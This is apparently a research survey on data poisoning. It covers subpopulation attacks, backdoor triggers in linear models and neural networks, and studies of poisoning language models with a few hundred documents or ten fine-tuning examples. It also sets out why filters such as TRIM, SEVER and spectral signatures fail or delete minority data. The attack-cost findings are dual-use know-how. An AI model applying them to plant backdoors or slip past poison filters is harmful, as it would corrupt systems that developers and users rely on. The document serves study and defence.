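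The strongest predictor of how much poison an attack needed was the *loss difference*. Rose and colleagues computed it by finding the best model they could that fails on the group, then subtracting the clean model's loss on the clean data from that model's loss on the same data. When the difference is small, the decision boundary can move across the group without crossing many other examples. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted the amount of poison. Two clusters in the same dataset were about the same size and distance from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, but one took twice as much poison as the other because of the data around it.

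The loss difference is also the excess risk, measured on the training data, of a model that fails on the group. A theorem that limits excess risk to B can therefore rule out that model only if its loss difference is larger than B. As a result, a bound on average loss gives the least protection to the groups that are easiest to attack.

The same pattern held for 2,736 groups in the census data, which the researchers defined by up to three features and limited to people who earned $50,000 or less. Groups tended to be easier to attack when many people with the same features earned more, because those people's labels already pulled the model towards the wrong answer. But the amount of poison needed still varied widely among groups of similar size with similar shares of high earners. Among women in clerical jobs, for example, attacking those listed as "not in family" took poison equal to about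 7% of the training data, while attacking those listed as "unmarried" took about 2%, although the clean model was right about every member of both groups.

Rose and colleagues caution that a stronger attack might change the ranking, and that linear models may not represent larger ones. A linear model uses the same straight boundary for every group, whereas a neural network can bend its boundary around a single group, and how tightly depends on its capacity.

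### Model size and group size

Gupta and colleagues tested this with 1,626 attacks on census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. They relabelled group members instead of adding new ones, so at r = 2, two-thirds of the group's training labels were wrong. At that level, the largest models lost 89% more accuracy on the attacked groups than the smallest models on the census data, 45% more on the comments and 22% more on the photographs.

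Model capacity mattered most for medium-sized groups. On a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, the smallest language model, BERT Tiny, lost 2 points of accuracy at r = 2, while the larger BERT Medium lost 82. On the largest groups, models of all sizes lost about the same amount of accuracy. The smallest groups were hard to poison, and accuracy on them fell by an average of 4 points in the comment data and 9 in the photographs.

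This conflicts with the theorem, in which small groups take the fewest poisoned examples to attack. A learner that made a separate decision for each group would get a group wrong whenever two-thirds of its labels were wrong, however small the group. These networks evidently don't decide that way for every annotated group. A group such as older, slim celebrities with pale skin, blond hair and no beard may be spread across many kinds of photograph in the network's features, so poisoning some members has little effect on its predictions for the rest.

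Clusters behave differently because they come from a network's own features, and the face cluster with only 29 training images lost 50 points. The groups in Feldman's theory similarly depend on how the learner represents its inputs, so they need not match human categories. An attacker willing to harm any group can therefore pick a small cluster that the model already separates, but harming a particular minority may be harder.

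Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays after relabelling between 5% and 100% of one group's positive cases as healthy. This mostly degraded performance on the attacked group, but also on similar patients. When they attacked females under 20, performance relative to the average worsened for males under 20 but not for the females.

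Patients under 20 made up about 6% of the training images and were the most exposed age group in all three network designs. Patients aged 40 to 60, who made up 44%, were the least exposed. The researchers excluded patients over 80 because there were too few to judge.

Whether small groups are more vulnerable in general depends on the measure. Kulkarni and colleagues tried three, all based on how quickly the rate of missed diagnoses rose as they relabelled more cases. Two had a correlation with group size of almost −0.9, so smaller groups looked much more vulnerable. The third had a correlation of +0.34, which was not statistically significant. They used the third because it best showed which groups an attack had affected.

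Studies disagree partly because they measure poison in different units. Rose and colleagues count it as a share of the whole training set, while Gupta, Kulkarni and their colleagues count it as a share of the group. Poison equal to 10% of a small group may be only a few examples.

### Task groups in language models

Tests on larger, more recent models use a different kind of subpopulation. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses a type of task, such as writing a poem from a title. The attacker wants the model to mention a particular thing in every poem, such as the year 1997 or Guatemala, and to behave normally on other tasks. The attack needs no trigger, because any ordinary request for a poem sets off the behaviour.

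One study fine-tuned 12 open-weight language models (2 to 32 billion parameters) on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. In the poem task, the attacker's content appeared in 38.8% of outputs on average, and in more than 70% for 11 of the 12 models under the version of the attack that worked best on each. On other tasks, it appeared in 0.47% of outputs on average and in at most 6.6% in any setting. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one point on average.

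When the attacker wanted any year from a certain range, the models learned the rule instead of just copying the poison. The 10 poisoned examples contained 7 different years, and the models produced 39 on average. When the target was people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

Model size had no significant effect, unlike in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also found little effect of size for trigger attacks, where 250 poisoned documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

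The training method mattered far more. These results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when the developer trained all the weights. Tasks with longer inputs were also harder to poison. The rate fell to 22% for stories based on a short summary and to 12% for stories based on a list of facts.

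The clean data in these experiments contained no examples of the attacked task, so the poison was the only fine-tuning data about it. A rare group that the clean sample misses is in the same position. A developer whose data included many ordinary poems would probably be harder to attack, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

Languages with little online text could be exposed for a similar reason. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that an attacker may find it easier to saturate the text available in such a language, though the paper does not test this.

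## Why does a bound on ordinary data say nothing about inputs carrying a trigger?

A bound B on average error limits the error on a group to B/p, where p is the group's share of the clean data. Ordinary photographs don't have the attacker's trigger, a pattern of pixels in the corner, so p is zero for inputs with the trigger and the bound doesn't limit the error on them. A model can be wrong about all such inputs and still have zero average error on clean data.

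The attacker still has to get the learner to choose such a model. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when this is possible.

### What counts as success

Manoj and Blum describe a trigger as a *patch function*, which changes an input without changing its correct label. For example, a spam email with an invisible extra pixel is still spam. The learner picks a classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training set from a class that contains the correct rule h*.

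The attacker knows the clean distribution and h*, and chooses a patch and a target label. The attacker then draws m clean inputs that have the other label, patches them, gives them the target label and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds if

1. every added example has the wrong label,
2. some classifier in the class fits all the clean and poisoned examples, and
3. with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's classifier gives the target label to at least a share 1 − ε of new patched inputs from the other class, however many clean examples there are.

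The second condition keeps the training error at zero, so the learner has no warning. The chosen classifier also fits the clean sample, so with enough clean examples its error on ordinary inputs is small.

### A coordinate that the data never use

Suppose each input has three coordinates. In the clean data, x₁ is spread evenly over the values from −1 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 1, x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and x₃ is always 0. The correct label is the sign of x₁. The patch adds 0.1 to x₃, and the target label is +1.

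Consider the classifiers

h(x) = sign(x₁ + c·x₃).

On clean data the second term is zero, so the classifier is perfect for every value of c, and no amount of clean data helps the learner choose c. On a patched input the score is x₁ + 0.1c. With c = 20 this is x₁ + 2, which is at least 1, so the classifier outputs +1 for every patched input and misclassifies all those whose correct label is −1.

Manoj and Blum prove that such an attack works whenever the clean inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace of the input space and the patch adds a vector perpendicular to that subspace. The same proof covers nonlinear features, as long as some feature is zero on all clean inputs and the patch makes it nonzero.

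The poison determines c. A poisoned example fits only if 0.1c is larger than its |x₁|. Suppose the learner has learned the other weights from clean data and picks the smallest c that fits. The attack then fails on a new patched input only if its |x₁| is larger than that of all m poisoned examples, which happens with probability 1/(m + 1). With 99 poisoned examples, the attack works on 99% of inputs on average. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this calculation, so the result is the same whether η is 1% or 0.00001%. In the general theorem, the attacker needs on the order of (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, regardless of the size of the clean set.

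x₃ is zero in every clean example, so these examples can't counteract the poison here as they can when the target is a natural group.

Experiments on language models also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every model size, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. 100 documents were not enough. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the trigger reliably, even when almost half of the training set was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, and a larger clean set gave no protection.

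The attacker may not need to know which directions the data leave unused. A random vector of length 1 in d dimensions has a component of length about √(s/d) in the data's s-dimensional subspace. This is about 0.03 if s = 10 and d = 10,000, so nearly all of the vector's length lies in unused directions. If every clean input is farther than this from the true boundary, adding the vector changes no correct label. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works with high probability once d is at least of order s·log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin, the smallest distance between a clean input and the boundary.

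### Memorization capacity

The attack on the three-dimensional data works because the class contains classifiers that agree on all clean inputs but disagree on patched ones. Manoj and Blum measure this freedom with the *memorization capacity*, the largest k for which there are k non-overlapping sets of inputs such that, however one assigns a label to each set, some classifier in the class gives the sets those labels and agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1. The capacity is never larger than the VC dimension. In the example it is at least 1, because c = 20 gives the patched inputs the label +1 and c = −20 gives them −1. For linear classifiers on an s-dimensional subspace it is at least d − s.

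Memorization capacity counts only the freedom a classifier has left once it is perfect on the clean task. This differs from memorization in Feldman's sense, which improves accuracy on rare groups.

An attack exists exactly when the capacity is at least 1, where the capacity counts only sets that the allowed patches can produce from inputs of the non-target class. In that case, some classifier fits both the clean data and the poison, and the learner picks such a classifier. With enough poisoned examples, that classifier also gives the target label to new patched inputs. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once, each with its own target label.

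For the converse, suppose an attack succeeds no matter how small the required error is. If patched inputs made up a positive share of the clean distribution, a classifier that misclassified most of them would have a clean error close to that share, and a large enough clean sample would rule that classifier out. Their share must therefore be zero. The poisoned classifier gives them the target label, h* gives them the correct one, and the two agree on clean data, so the capacity is at least 1.

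The capacity can be zero. If clean inputs fill a convex region in all d dimensions, except on the correct linear boundary through the origin, any tilt of that boundary changes the label of some region with positive probability. But other classes of rules can have positive capacity even when the data fill the whole space. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label switches once along the line, and the learner may use rules with up to 11 switches. Giving one isolated point the wrong label takes two extra switches and doesn't change the average error, so the ten unused switches leave the attacker room for at least five triggers.

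### Limiting the size of the weights

In the example, the attack needs a large weight on x₃ because the trigger is small. A learner that limits the size of its weights can therefore block it. Suppose the learner wants every training example to have a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and allows only weight vectors w of length at most 1/γ, which is just enough to fit the clean data. Let the patch move inputs by at most γ. If w fitted both a clean input x with the label −1 and its patched version with the label +1, then

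w·x ≤ −1 and w·patch(x) ≥ 1, so ‖w‖ ≥ 2/‖patch(x) − x‖ ≥ 2/γ.

Manoj and Blum conclude that with enough clean and poisoned examples, no allowed classifier fits all of them, so the learner can detect that something is wrong. In the example, γ is 0.2 and the limit on the weights is 5. Fitting the clean data takes a weight of 5 on x₁, and fitting the poison as well would take a weight of about 60 on x₃. Within the limit, the trigger can shift a score by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is too little to flip an input with a score of −1.

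However, the learner has to know the clean margin in advance and can't safely estimate it from the poisoned data. A failure to fit is also weak evidence of poisoning when ordinary label noise already makes a perfect fit impossible.

### Adversarial training and filtering

A learner that knows which patches are possible can use *adversarial training*, which fits the model to the worst allowed alteration of each example. This minimises the *robust loss*, the share of examples on which some allowed patch makes the classifier wrong. To keep this loss low, the classifier must label a clean −1 input as −1 under every patch, but the poisoned data include its patched version with the label +1. No classifier can satisfy both, so a heavily poisoned training set has a high robust loss and the learner can reject it. If the robust loss is low, the classifier also resists patches on new inputs. The proof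 assumes that the learner can find the minimum and has enough data for the training loss to match the loss on new inputs.

Manoj and Blum tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The trigger was an "X" in the top left corner, and the attacker wanted the model to classify any digit carrying it as a zero. Adversarial training allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

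| Poisoned share η | Trigger success, ordinary training | Trigger success, adversarial training | Robust loss on the training set | Clean test error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 6% |

With ordinary training, clean test error stayed between 1% and 2% although the trigger always worked. Adversarial training worked better as a defence than as a way to detect poisoning. At η = 5%, the robust loss was only 4 points above its clean value. A developer without trusted data wouldn't know that clean value, and the estimates have a margin of error of about 2 points. MNIST is also unusually easy to train a robust classifier on.

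A developer could instead look for the poisoned examples and delete them. Manoj and Blum show that this is nearly the same problem as learning a classifier that resists all allowed patches. In one direction, if a filter removes enough poison and little clean data, adversarial training on the remaining data gives a robust classifier. The proof works for η up to 1/3.

Conversely, any algorithm that learns a robust classifier from poisoned data can also be used to clean that data, up to constants, so robust learning is statistically no easier than filtering. The developer splits the training set into two random halves, trains a classifier on each, and deletes every example whose label differs from the prediction of the classifier trained on the other half. A robust classifier gives patched inputs their correct labels, so this removes nearly all the poison and few of the clean examples. The proof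 needs η ≤ 1/6 and an algorithm that tolerates twice the actual share of poison. The two problems are also computationally equivalent if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as it can for linear classifiers and simple sets of patches. The theorem doesn't establish whether practical filters such as spectral signatures, which look for outliers in a network's features, remove enough poison.

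### From linear models to neural networks

Manoj and Blum note that their results don't automatically cover neural networks, because arguments based on VC dimension can't explain why networks do well on new data. Real data also rarely leave a direction completely unused.

If x₃ in the example varied slightly in the clean data, with a normal distribution, the memorization capacity for this patch would be zero, because every patched input could occur naturally. The attack would still work almost as well. A weight of 20 on x₃ would cause practically no errors on clean inputs if the standard deviation were 0.001, and errors on about 2% of them if it were 0.01. A bound on average error therefore restricts the attacker only when the clean data vary enough along the trigger's direction.

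*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for regularised linear models trained on normally distributed classes, with about as many dimensions as examples. For squared loss, the most damaging trigger of a given size points in the direction in which the data vary least. The paper also shows that a stronger trigger in the poisoned examples can weaken the attack if the test-time trigger stays the same size. In the three-dimensional example, the model fits poisoned examples with x₃ = 1 as soon as c exceeds 1. A test-time trigger of 0.1 then moves the score by only about 0.1, too little to change any answer. An 18-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with η = 5% showed both effects, although the proofs don't cover it.

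Unlike linear models, networks learn their own features. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear model to a single neuron that can also use the square of one feature, with both trained by least squares. Let α be the trigger's strength.

- In the linear model, the poison tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to ηα. A triggered input moves a distance α in that direction, so the effect on its score is proportional to ηα².
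- In the neuron, the coefficient of the squared feature grows as ηα², and the trigger raises that feature by about α². The effect is proportional to ηα⁴.

If η falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger to keep working in the linear model but only 10 times stronger in the neuron. Clean accuracy changes only by an amount of order η² in both models. In simulated data with the averages and covariances of two MNIST digits, a trigger at η = 0.5% succeeded 97% of the time with the neuron and 15% with the linear model. The theory assumes the neuron already has the best feature for detecting the trigger. When gradient descent had to find the feature, the learned feature's overlap with the trigger was 60% to 95% of the maximum.

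The formulas in the paper imply that triggers are easiest to plant in directions where the data vary little, as Flynn and colleagues found, although a remark in the text states the opposite. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) found the same dependence on ηα² in ridge regression, where the learned weights align with the trigger.

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for why language models learn a trigger from a near-constant number of poisoned documents, but it is only a partial explanation. Under their law, a training set 20 times larger with the same number of poisoned examples needs a trigger about twice as strong, whereas the language models learned the same trigger from the same number of documents. In least squares, the clean data vary in every direction, including the trigger's, so the poisoned share of the training set matters. An invented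 trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, which is closer to Manoj and Blum's unused coordinate.

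## Do robust training and outlier removal stop these attacks?

A developer who suspects poisoning can train a model on all the data, score each example by how badly it fits, delete the worst and train again. Four well-known defences work roughly like this. TRIM and SEVER come from robust statistics and aim to keep the average error low, while spectral signatures and activation clustering look for triggers. Each works well against the kind of attack it was designed for. When an attack targets a single group, these defences help a lot for some groups and not at all for others.

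### Four ways to pick out bad examples

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski et al., 2018) studies poisoned linear regression and proposes TRIM, which scores each example by its loss. TRIM assumes the developer expects m bad examples among N.

1. Fit the model to a random N − m examples.
2. Compute the loss of all N examples under this model and keep the N − m with the lowest loss.
3. Refit the model to those, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

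No step can raise the loss, and there are finitely many subsets, so the procedure always ends, though possibly not at the best subset. The developer also has to guess m. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that guessing too low leaves poison in the data and guessing too high deletes useful clean examples. Both mistakes raise the test error.

SEVER, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues, scores examples by their gradients. Bad examples can move the trained parameters a long way only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction, and in that case the gradients of the whole dataset vary unusually strongly along that direction. SEVER trains the model, computes the gradient gᵢ of each example and the mean gradient ḡ, and finds the direction v of greatest variance. Each example then gets the score

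τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².

If the scores add up to less than a threshold, SEVER stops. Otherwise it draws a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, deletes every example whose score reaches it, and trains again. In the experiments, the researchers instead deleted a fixed share of the data in each round.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) applies almost the same score to a network's features. It scores each class separately, using each example's feature vector in place of its gradient, then deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains once. The number deleted is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples expected. The method relies on the network learning the trigger. If a plane with a trigger is labeled "bird", the trigger is the only evidence for that label, so training should make it stand out in the features. The same score computed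 on raw pixels didn't find the poison.

They also prove when this works. Suppose a share ρ of a class is poisoned, and the features of both the clean and the poisoned examples have variance at most σ² in every direction. If the two means are a distance Δ apart with

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ρ,

then some cutoff on the score deletes all but a share ρ of the poison and less than a share ρ of the clean examples. The poison adds ρ(1 − ρ)Δ² to the variance along the line between the means, and this has to dominate σ² for v to point that way. The less poison there is, the farther away it must lie. At ρ = 10% the distance must be about 8σ, and at 1% about 24σ. These figures are sufficient rather than necessary, and Tran and colleagues didn't try to find the best constant.

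Activation clustering also handles one class at a time. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, reduce them to ten numbers per example, and use k-means to split the examples into two clusters. K-means always finds two clusters, even in a clean class, so the developer must still decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and then use it to label that cluster. If the model assigns most of the cluster to another class, the cluster is probably poison. A test that needs no retraining flags a cluster that is much smaller than the other, since clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30.

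### The attacks they stop

TRIM's designers tested it on records of patients, loans and houses, with poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. The attack raised the mean squared error of some undefended models by a factor of more than 100. At the highest rate, it changed the predicted dose of a blood thinner by at least 139% for half the patients. With TRIM, the error was usually within 1% of its value without poisoning. Older robust methods, such as regression with the Huber loss, sometimes did worse than no defence.

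When 1% of a spam filter's training examples were poisoned, SEVER kept the error to 7.4% under the worst attack tested, while six simpler methods had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. The error without poison was 3%. One simpler method, deleting examples with high loss, failed because the poisoned examples' losses were well within the range of the clean ones. At 3% contamination, SEVER's error was 13.5% after two rounds of deletion, because some poisoned examples were classified correctly at first and had zero gradients until the first deletions changed the model. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less.

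Tran and colleagues added 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The trained network then gave the attacker's label to 90% to nearly 100% of test images with the trigger. After one round of deletion, at most 7 poisoned images were left in their main experiments, and the retrained network gave triggered images that label about as often as a clean network did. They merged cats and dogs into one class to test whether natural variety could hide the poison, and their method still found nearly all of it. Activation clustering also separated poisoned from clean examples with almost 100% accuracy on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, even when Chen and colleagues merged three digits into one class.

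Chen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A network must distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs to classify clean images, so a stop sign with a trigger and the label "speed limit" still has different features from a real speed limit sign. Training doesn't require the network to learn differences within a class, so a clean class doesn't split as sharply.

By the same reasoning, spectral signatures should have trouble with poisoned examples that resemble the class they are labelled as. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. Spectral signatures found none of these images for most pairs of classes and about half for one pair, even though the researchers specified which class to search.

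Defences for average accuracy don't protect against triggers either. Tran and colleagues could not reliably detect the poisoned images using several methods from robust optimisation, the family that SEVER belongs to. This is unsurprising, because a trigger can work perfectly without raising the average loss on clean data.

### What the theorems leave out

SEVER's theorem assumes that the gradients of the clean examples have variance at most σ² in every direction. Under this assumption, it bounds the norm of the gradient of the average clean loss to order σ√η and, for convex losses, also bounds the excess risk.

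A model that fails on a small group can satisfy all of this. Suppose the group makes up a share p of the population and its average gradient at the final parameters has length G. Suppose also that the model is optimal for everyone else, so their average gradient is zero. The gradient for the whole population then has length pG. The difference between the group and the rest adds p(1 − p)G² to the variance of the gradients, so the assumption requires G to be at most about σ/√p. For a group of share η, this gives

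pG ≈ η · σ/√η = σ√η,

which is the size the theorem permits. At η = 1%, the group's own gradient can be 10σ. Its loss would fall steeply if the parameters moved in its favour, but the group is too small for this to matter in the average. None of the failures below contradicts the theorem, which limits only the average.

TRIM's guarantee has a similar gap that is easier to see. It bounds the average error on only some of the clean examples. Suppose there are n clean examples and αn poisoned ones. The theorem concerns the best possible choice of n examples to keep, which the algorithm may not find. Keeping exactly the clean examples is one option, so the best choice has a total loss no larger than that of a model trained on clean data alone. At most αn of the kept examples are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. Therefore, for any data and any attack, the average error on some (1 − α)n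 of the clean examples is at most 1/(1 − α) times what it would have been without poison, or 1.25 times at α = 20%.

The theorem doesn't cover the other αn clean examples. The paper argues that when α is small, the error on the covered examples will be close to the error on all the clean examples. This would be reasonable if the uncovered examples were a random sample, but an attacker can influence which examples are uncovered. In a subpopulation attack with at least as many poisoned examples as clean group members, the uncovered examples can include the entire group.

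### Tests on attacked groups

Jagielski and colleagues tested all four defences on their subpopulation attacks. They gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer wouldn't know. The table shows the target damage, in percentage points, for the four worst-hit groups in the face data at r = 2, where r is again the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean group members. The developer's model is a pretrained network with a new last layer.

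| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM reduced the average damage from 33 points to about 12, and SEVER reduced it to about 18. But TRIM removed all of the damage to the first group and none of the damage to the fourth. Each group probably had only about 40 test images, so the rise from 24 to 26 points corresponds to less than one image.

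The results also varied with the amount of poison. At r = 1, SEVER reduced the average damage from 19 points to about 9, while TRIM reduced it to about 14. At r = 0.5, both nearly eliminated the damage in some groups, but neither helped one group, which lost 12 points with no defence, 12 with TRIM and 13 with SEVER. On film reviews, TRIM didn't help when the developer had trained only the last layers of the language model, and it reduced the damage by about 8% when the developer had trained all the layers.

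The defences against triggers did worse. Jagielski and colleagues tested them on the most damaged group in each dataset, with r = 1 for the face dataset and r = 2 for the review dataset.

| Data | Defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
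| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Activation clustering removed all of the roughly 40 poisoned face images, but it deleted about 1,800 images in total. Accuracy outside the targeted group fell by 3.8 points, and accuracy on the group itself hardly recovered, probably because many of the deleted images were useful. On the reviews, spectral signatures deleted 15% of the data but caught slightly less of the poison than the roughly 15% expected from random deletion.

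Tran and colleagues' condition helps to explain this. About 40 poisoned faces among some 3,500 of one gender are about 1% of the total, so the condition requires their features to be more than 20σ away from those of the rest. The trigger experiments used five to ten times that share. Subpopulation attacks also use ordinary photographs, which have no artificial pattern for the network to amplify.

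### When the poison is the local majority

Jagielski and colleagues use a small synthetic example to show how a filter can make an attack worse. The clean data consist of three clusters of 20 points each, and the attacker adds 30 mislabelled points to the second cluster. A logistic regression trained on all the data favours the poisoned label in that cluster because the poisoned points outnumber the clean ones. The poisoned points therefore have low loss and the clean ones have high loss. TRIM removes high-loss points, so it deletes clean points and then trains a model that is even less accurate on the cluster. SEVER failed in a similar way.

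TRIM's guarantee allows this outcome. With 30 poisoned points and 60 clean ones, α is 0.5, so the theorem covers only 30 of the clean points. The 20 clean points in the second cluster can all be among the 30 it leaves out.

For a learner that decides separately for each group, TRIM would fail like this whenever r is above 1, because nothing outside the group could show which label was right. Real models share parameters between groups, which is probably why TRIM could repair the first face group although poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones two to one. If the rest of the data still favours the correct label for the group, the poison keeps a high loss and TRIM can find it. Rose and colleagues' result on susceptibility suggests that the groups easiest to attack benefit least from this. A model can fail on those groups with little extra loss elsewhere, so the rest of the data gives little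 evidence against the poison.

### Minority examples and poison look alike

Poisoned examples and honest examples from rare groups can both be hard to fit. Poison filters delete hard-to-fit examples, while *group robustness* methods, which aim to make a model accurate on minority groups, give them more weight. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025) tested how this overlap affects both kinds of methods.

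Just Train Twice, a group robustness method, trains a heavily regularised model, then makes many copies of the examples it got wrong and adds them to the data for a second model. Researchers applied it to CelebA, a set of 162,770 celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up 0.9% of the set. The researchers poisoned 1% of the data by adding a white square to photographs of men who weren't blond and labelling them blond.

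The first model misclassified 96.7% of the blond men, 99.9% of the poisoned examples, and 9.8% of everyone else. Just Train Twice therefore selected nearly all the poison for extra weight and repeated each selected example 50 times. By these figures, the poison's share of the data rose from 1% to about 7.5%. The trigger then worked on 97.7% of test images. When the researchers removed the poison from the selected examples by hand, the trigger worked on 0.3%.

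Just Train Twice also made a subpopulation attack stronger. With 2% poison on CelebA, the attacked group lost 0.3% accuracy under ordinary training and 46.8% under Just Train Twice. The increase was smaller for other attacks and datasets. The success rate of a trigger attack on Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 bird photographs, rose from 0.5% to 20.4%, and that of a gradient-matching attack rose from 13.3% to 20%. A second method, which clusters a network's features and gives more weight to small clusters, had the same weakness.

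A developer can't simply avoid such methods, because they can improve accuracy on the worst-off group. With 0.5% poison, Just Train Twice raised that accuracy on CelebA from 41% to 83%.

### An impossibility result for ranking by loss

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, poison is harder to fit than any honest group. Suppose there are two classes with two groups in each, such as blond men and blond women. Let M be the highest average probability that the first model gives to the correct label in any honest group. The attacker copies examples from that group, the easiest to fit, and reverses their labels, so the model gives the false labels an average probability of 1 − M.

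Suppose false labels on any group get an average probability below M, which is plausible while poison is rare. If an honest group's labels average a, false labels on the same examples would average 1 − a. Since 1 − a must be less than M, a is greater than 1 − M. The poison therefore gets a lower average probability than every honest group, however small.

To extend this to individual examples, the theorem assumes that the probabilities for a poisoned and an honest example are independent and have the same standard deviation s. The poisoned example then has the higher loss with probability above 1 − ε if

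s ≤ √( 1/√(1 − ε) − 1 ) · (a − (1 − M))/2.

If M is 95% and the minority group's average is 45%, s must be at most 4.7 percentage points for the statement to hold with probability 90%. A network's confidence usually varies much more than that within a group, so in practice the theorem gives weak support for claims about individual examples.

The impossibility result is also narrow. It shows only that any method that gives extra weight to high-loss examples will select the poison first. The same ranking would help a filter, because deleting the highest-loss examples would remove the poison before the minority. But the filter would need to know exactly how many examples to delete, and the poison and minority examples couldn't overlap in difficulty.

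### Filters that delete minority examples

In practice, filters that remove poison can also remove minority examples. EPIc, a filter that repeatedly deletes examples whose gradients are far from the others, removed nearly all the poison in Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues' tests. It also removed blond men at a similar rate, but a much smaller share of the common groups. On a tenth of the CelebA data, accuracy on the worst-off group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when EPIc could not delete minority examples. Overall accuracy was 94% in both cases. On Waterbirds, the gap in worst-group accuracy was 3 to 7 points, about the size of the variation between training runs.

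A further experiment combined the two methods, so that Just Train Twice gave no extra weight to examples that EPIc had flagged. Reducing the attack's success below 1% in this way lowered accuracy on the worst-off group by more than 35 points. A filter that flagged only poisoned examples would have kept that accuracy above 80%.

The same conflict appears in *federated learning*, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a server. The server normally averages the updates. To resist malicious clients, it can instead take the median of each coordinate, or a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values. SparseFed applies only the largest changes, which here affect fewer than 5% of the parameters. The table shows how much lower each method's accuracy was than that of plain averaging, in percentage points. There were 100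 clients, and ten took part in each round.

| Method | Loss on the worst-off group | Loss overall |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 23.7 | −0.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.7 | 10.6 |
| SparseFed | 45.4 | 11.0 |
| SparseFed with momentum | 42.7 | 19.0 |
| SparseFed with momentum, minority data on 10% of clients | 55.1 | 12.3 |

The results for SparseFed varied by more than 20 points between runs, so we can't tell from them which method is worst. The result for the median is clearer, since it lowered accuracy for the worst-off group by almost 24 points and left overall accuracy unchanged. A median discards changes that only a few clients propose, whether those clients are attackers or the only ones with data on a rare group.

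Some newer filters get extra information from a trusted set of 10 to 1,000 clean examples, which they compare with the training data. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these filters to delete minority examples too if the trusted set contains groups in the same proportions as the training data. A trusted set with enough examples of every group might avoid this, but the researchers didn't test one, and someone would have to decide in advance which groups to include.

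## Would ordinary accuracy tests reveal such an attack?

A developer who can't filter out poisoned examples might still notice their effects before releasing the model. The standard check, measuring accuracy on a held-out test set, easily reveals a successful availability attack. But an attack on one group causes few extra errors, and the developer has to tell them apart from the errors a clean model would make.

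### A group of 50 in a test set of 10,000

Suppose a model gets 90% of 10,000 test inputs right. One group makes up 0.5% of the test set, or 50 inputs, and an attack cuts accuracy on that group from 90% to 20%. The worst-hit CIFAR-10 cluster in Jagielski and colleagues' attacks was in a similar position.

The group's errors rise from 5 to 40. Those 35 extra errors lower overall accuracy by 0.35 points. The standard error of the measured accuracy, which is its typical deviation due to the random choice of test inputs, is

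√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.3 points.

The fall is therefore only 1.2 standard errors, and a clean model would score that low on about one test set in eight.

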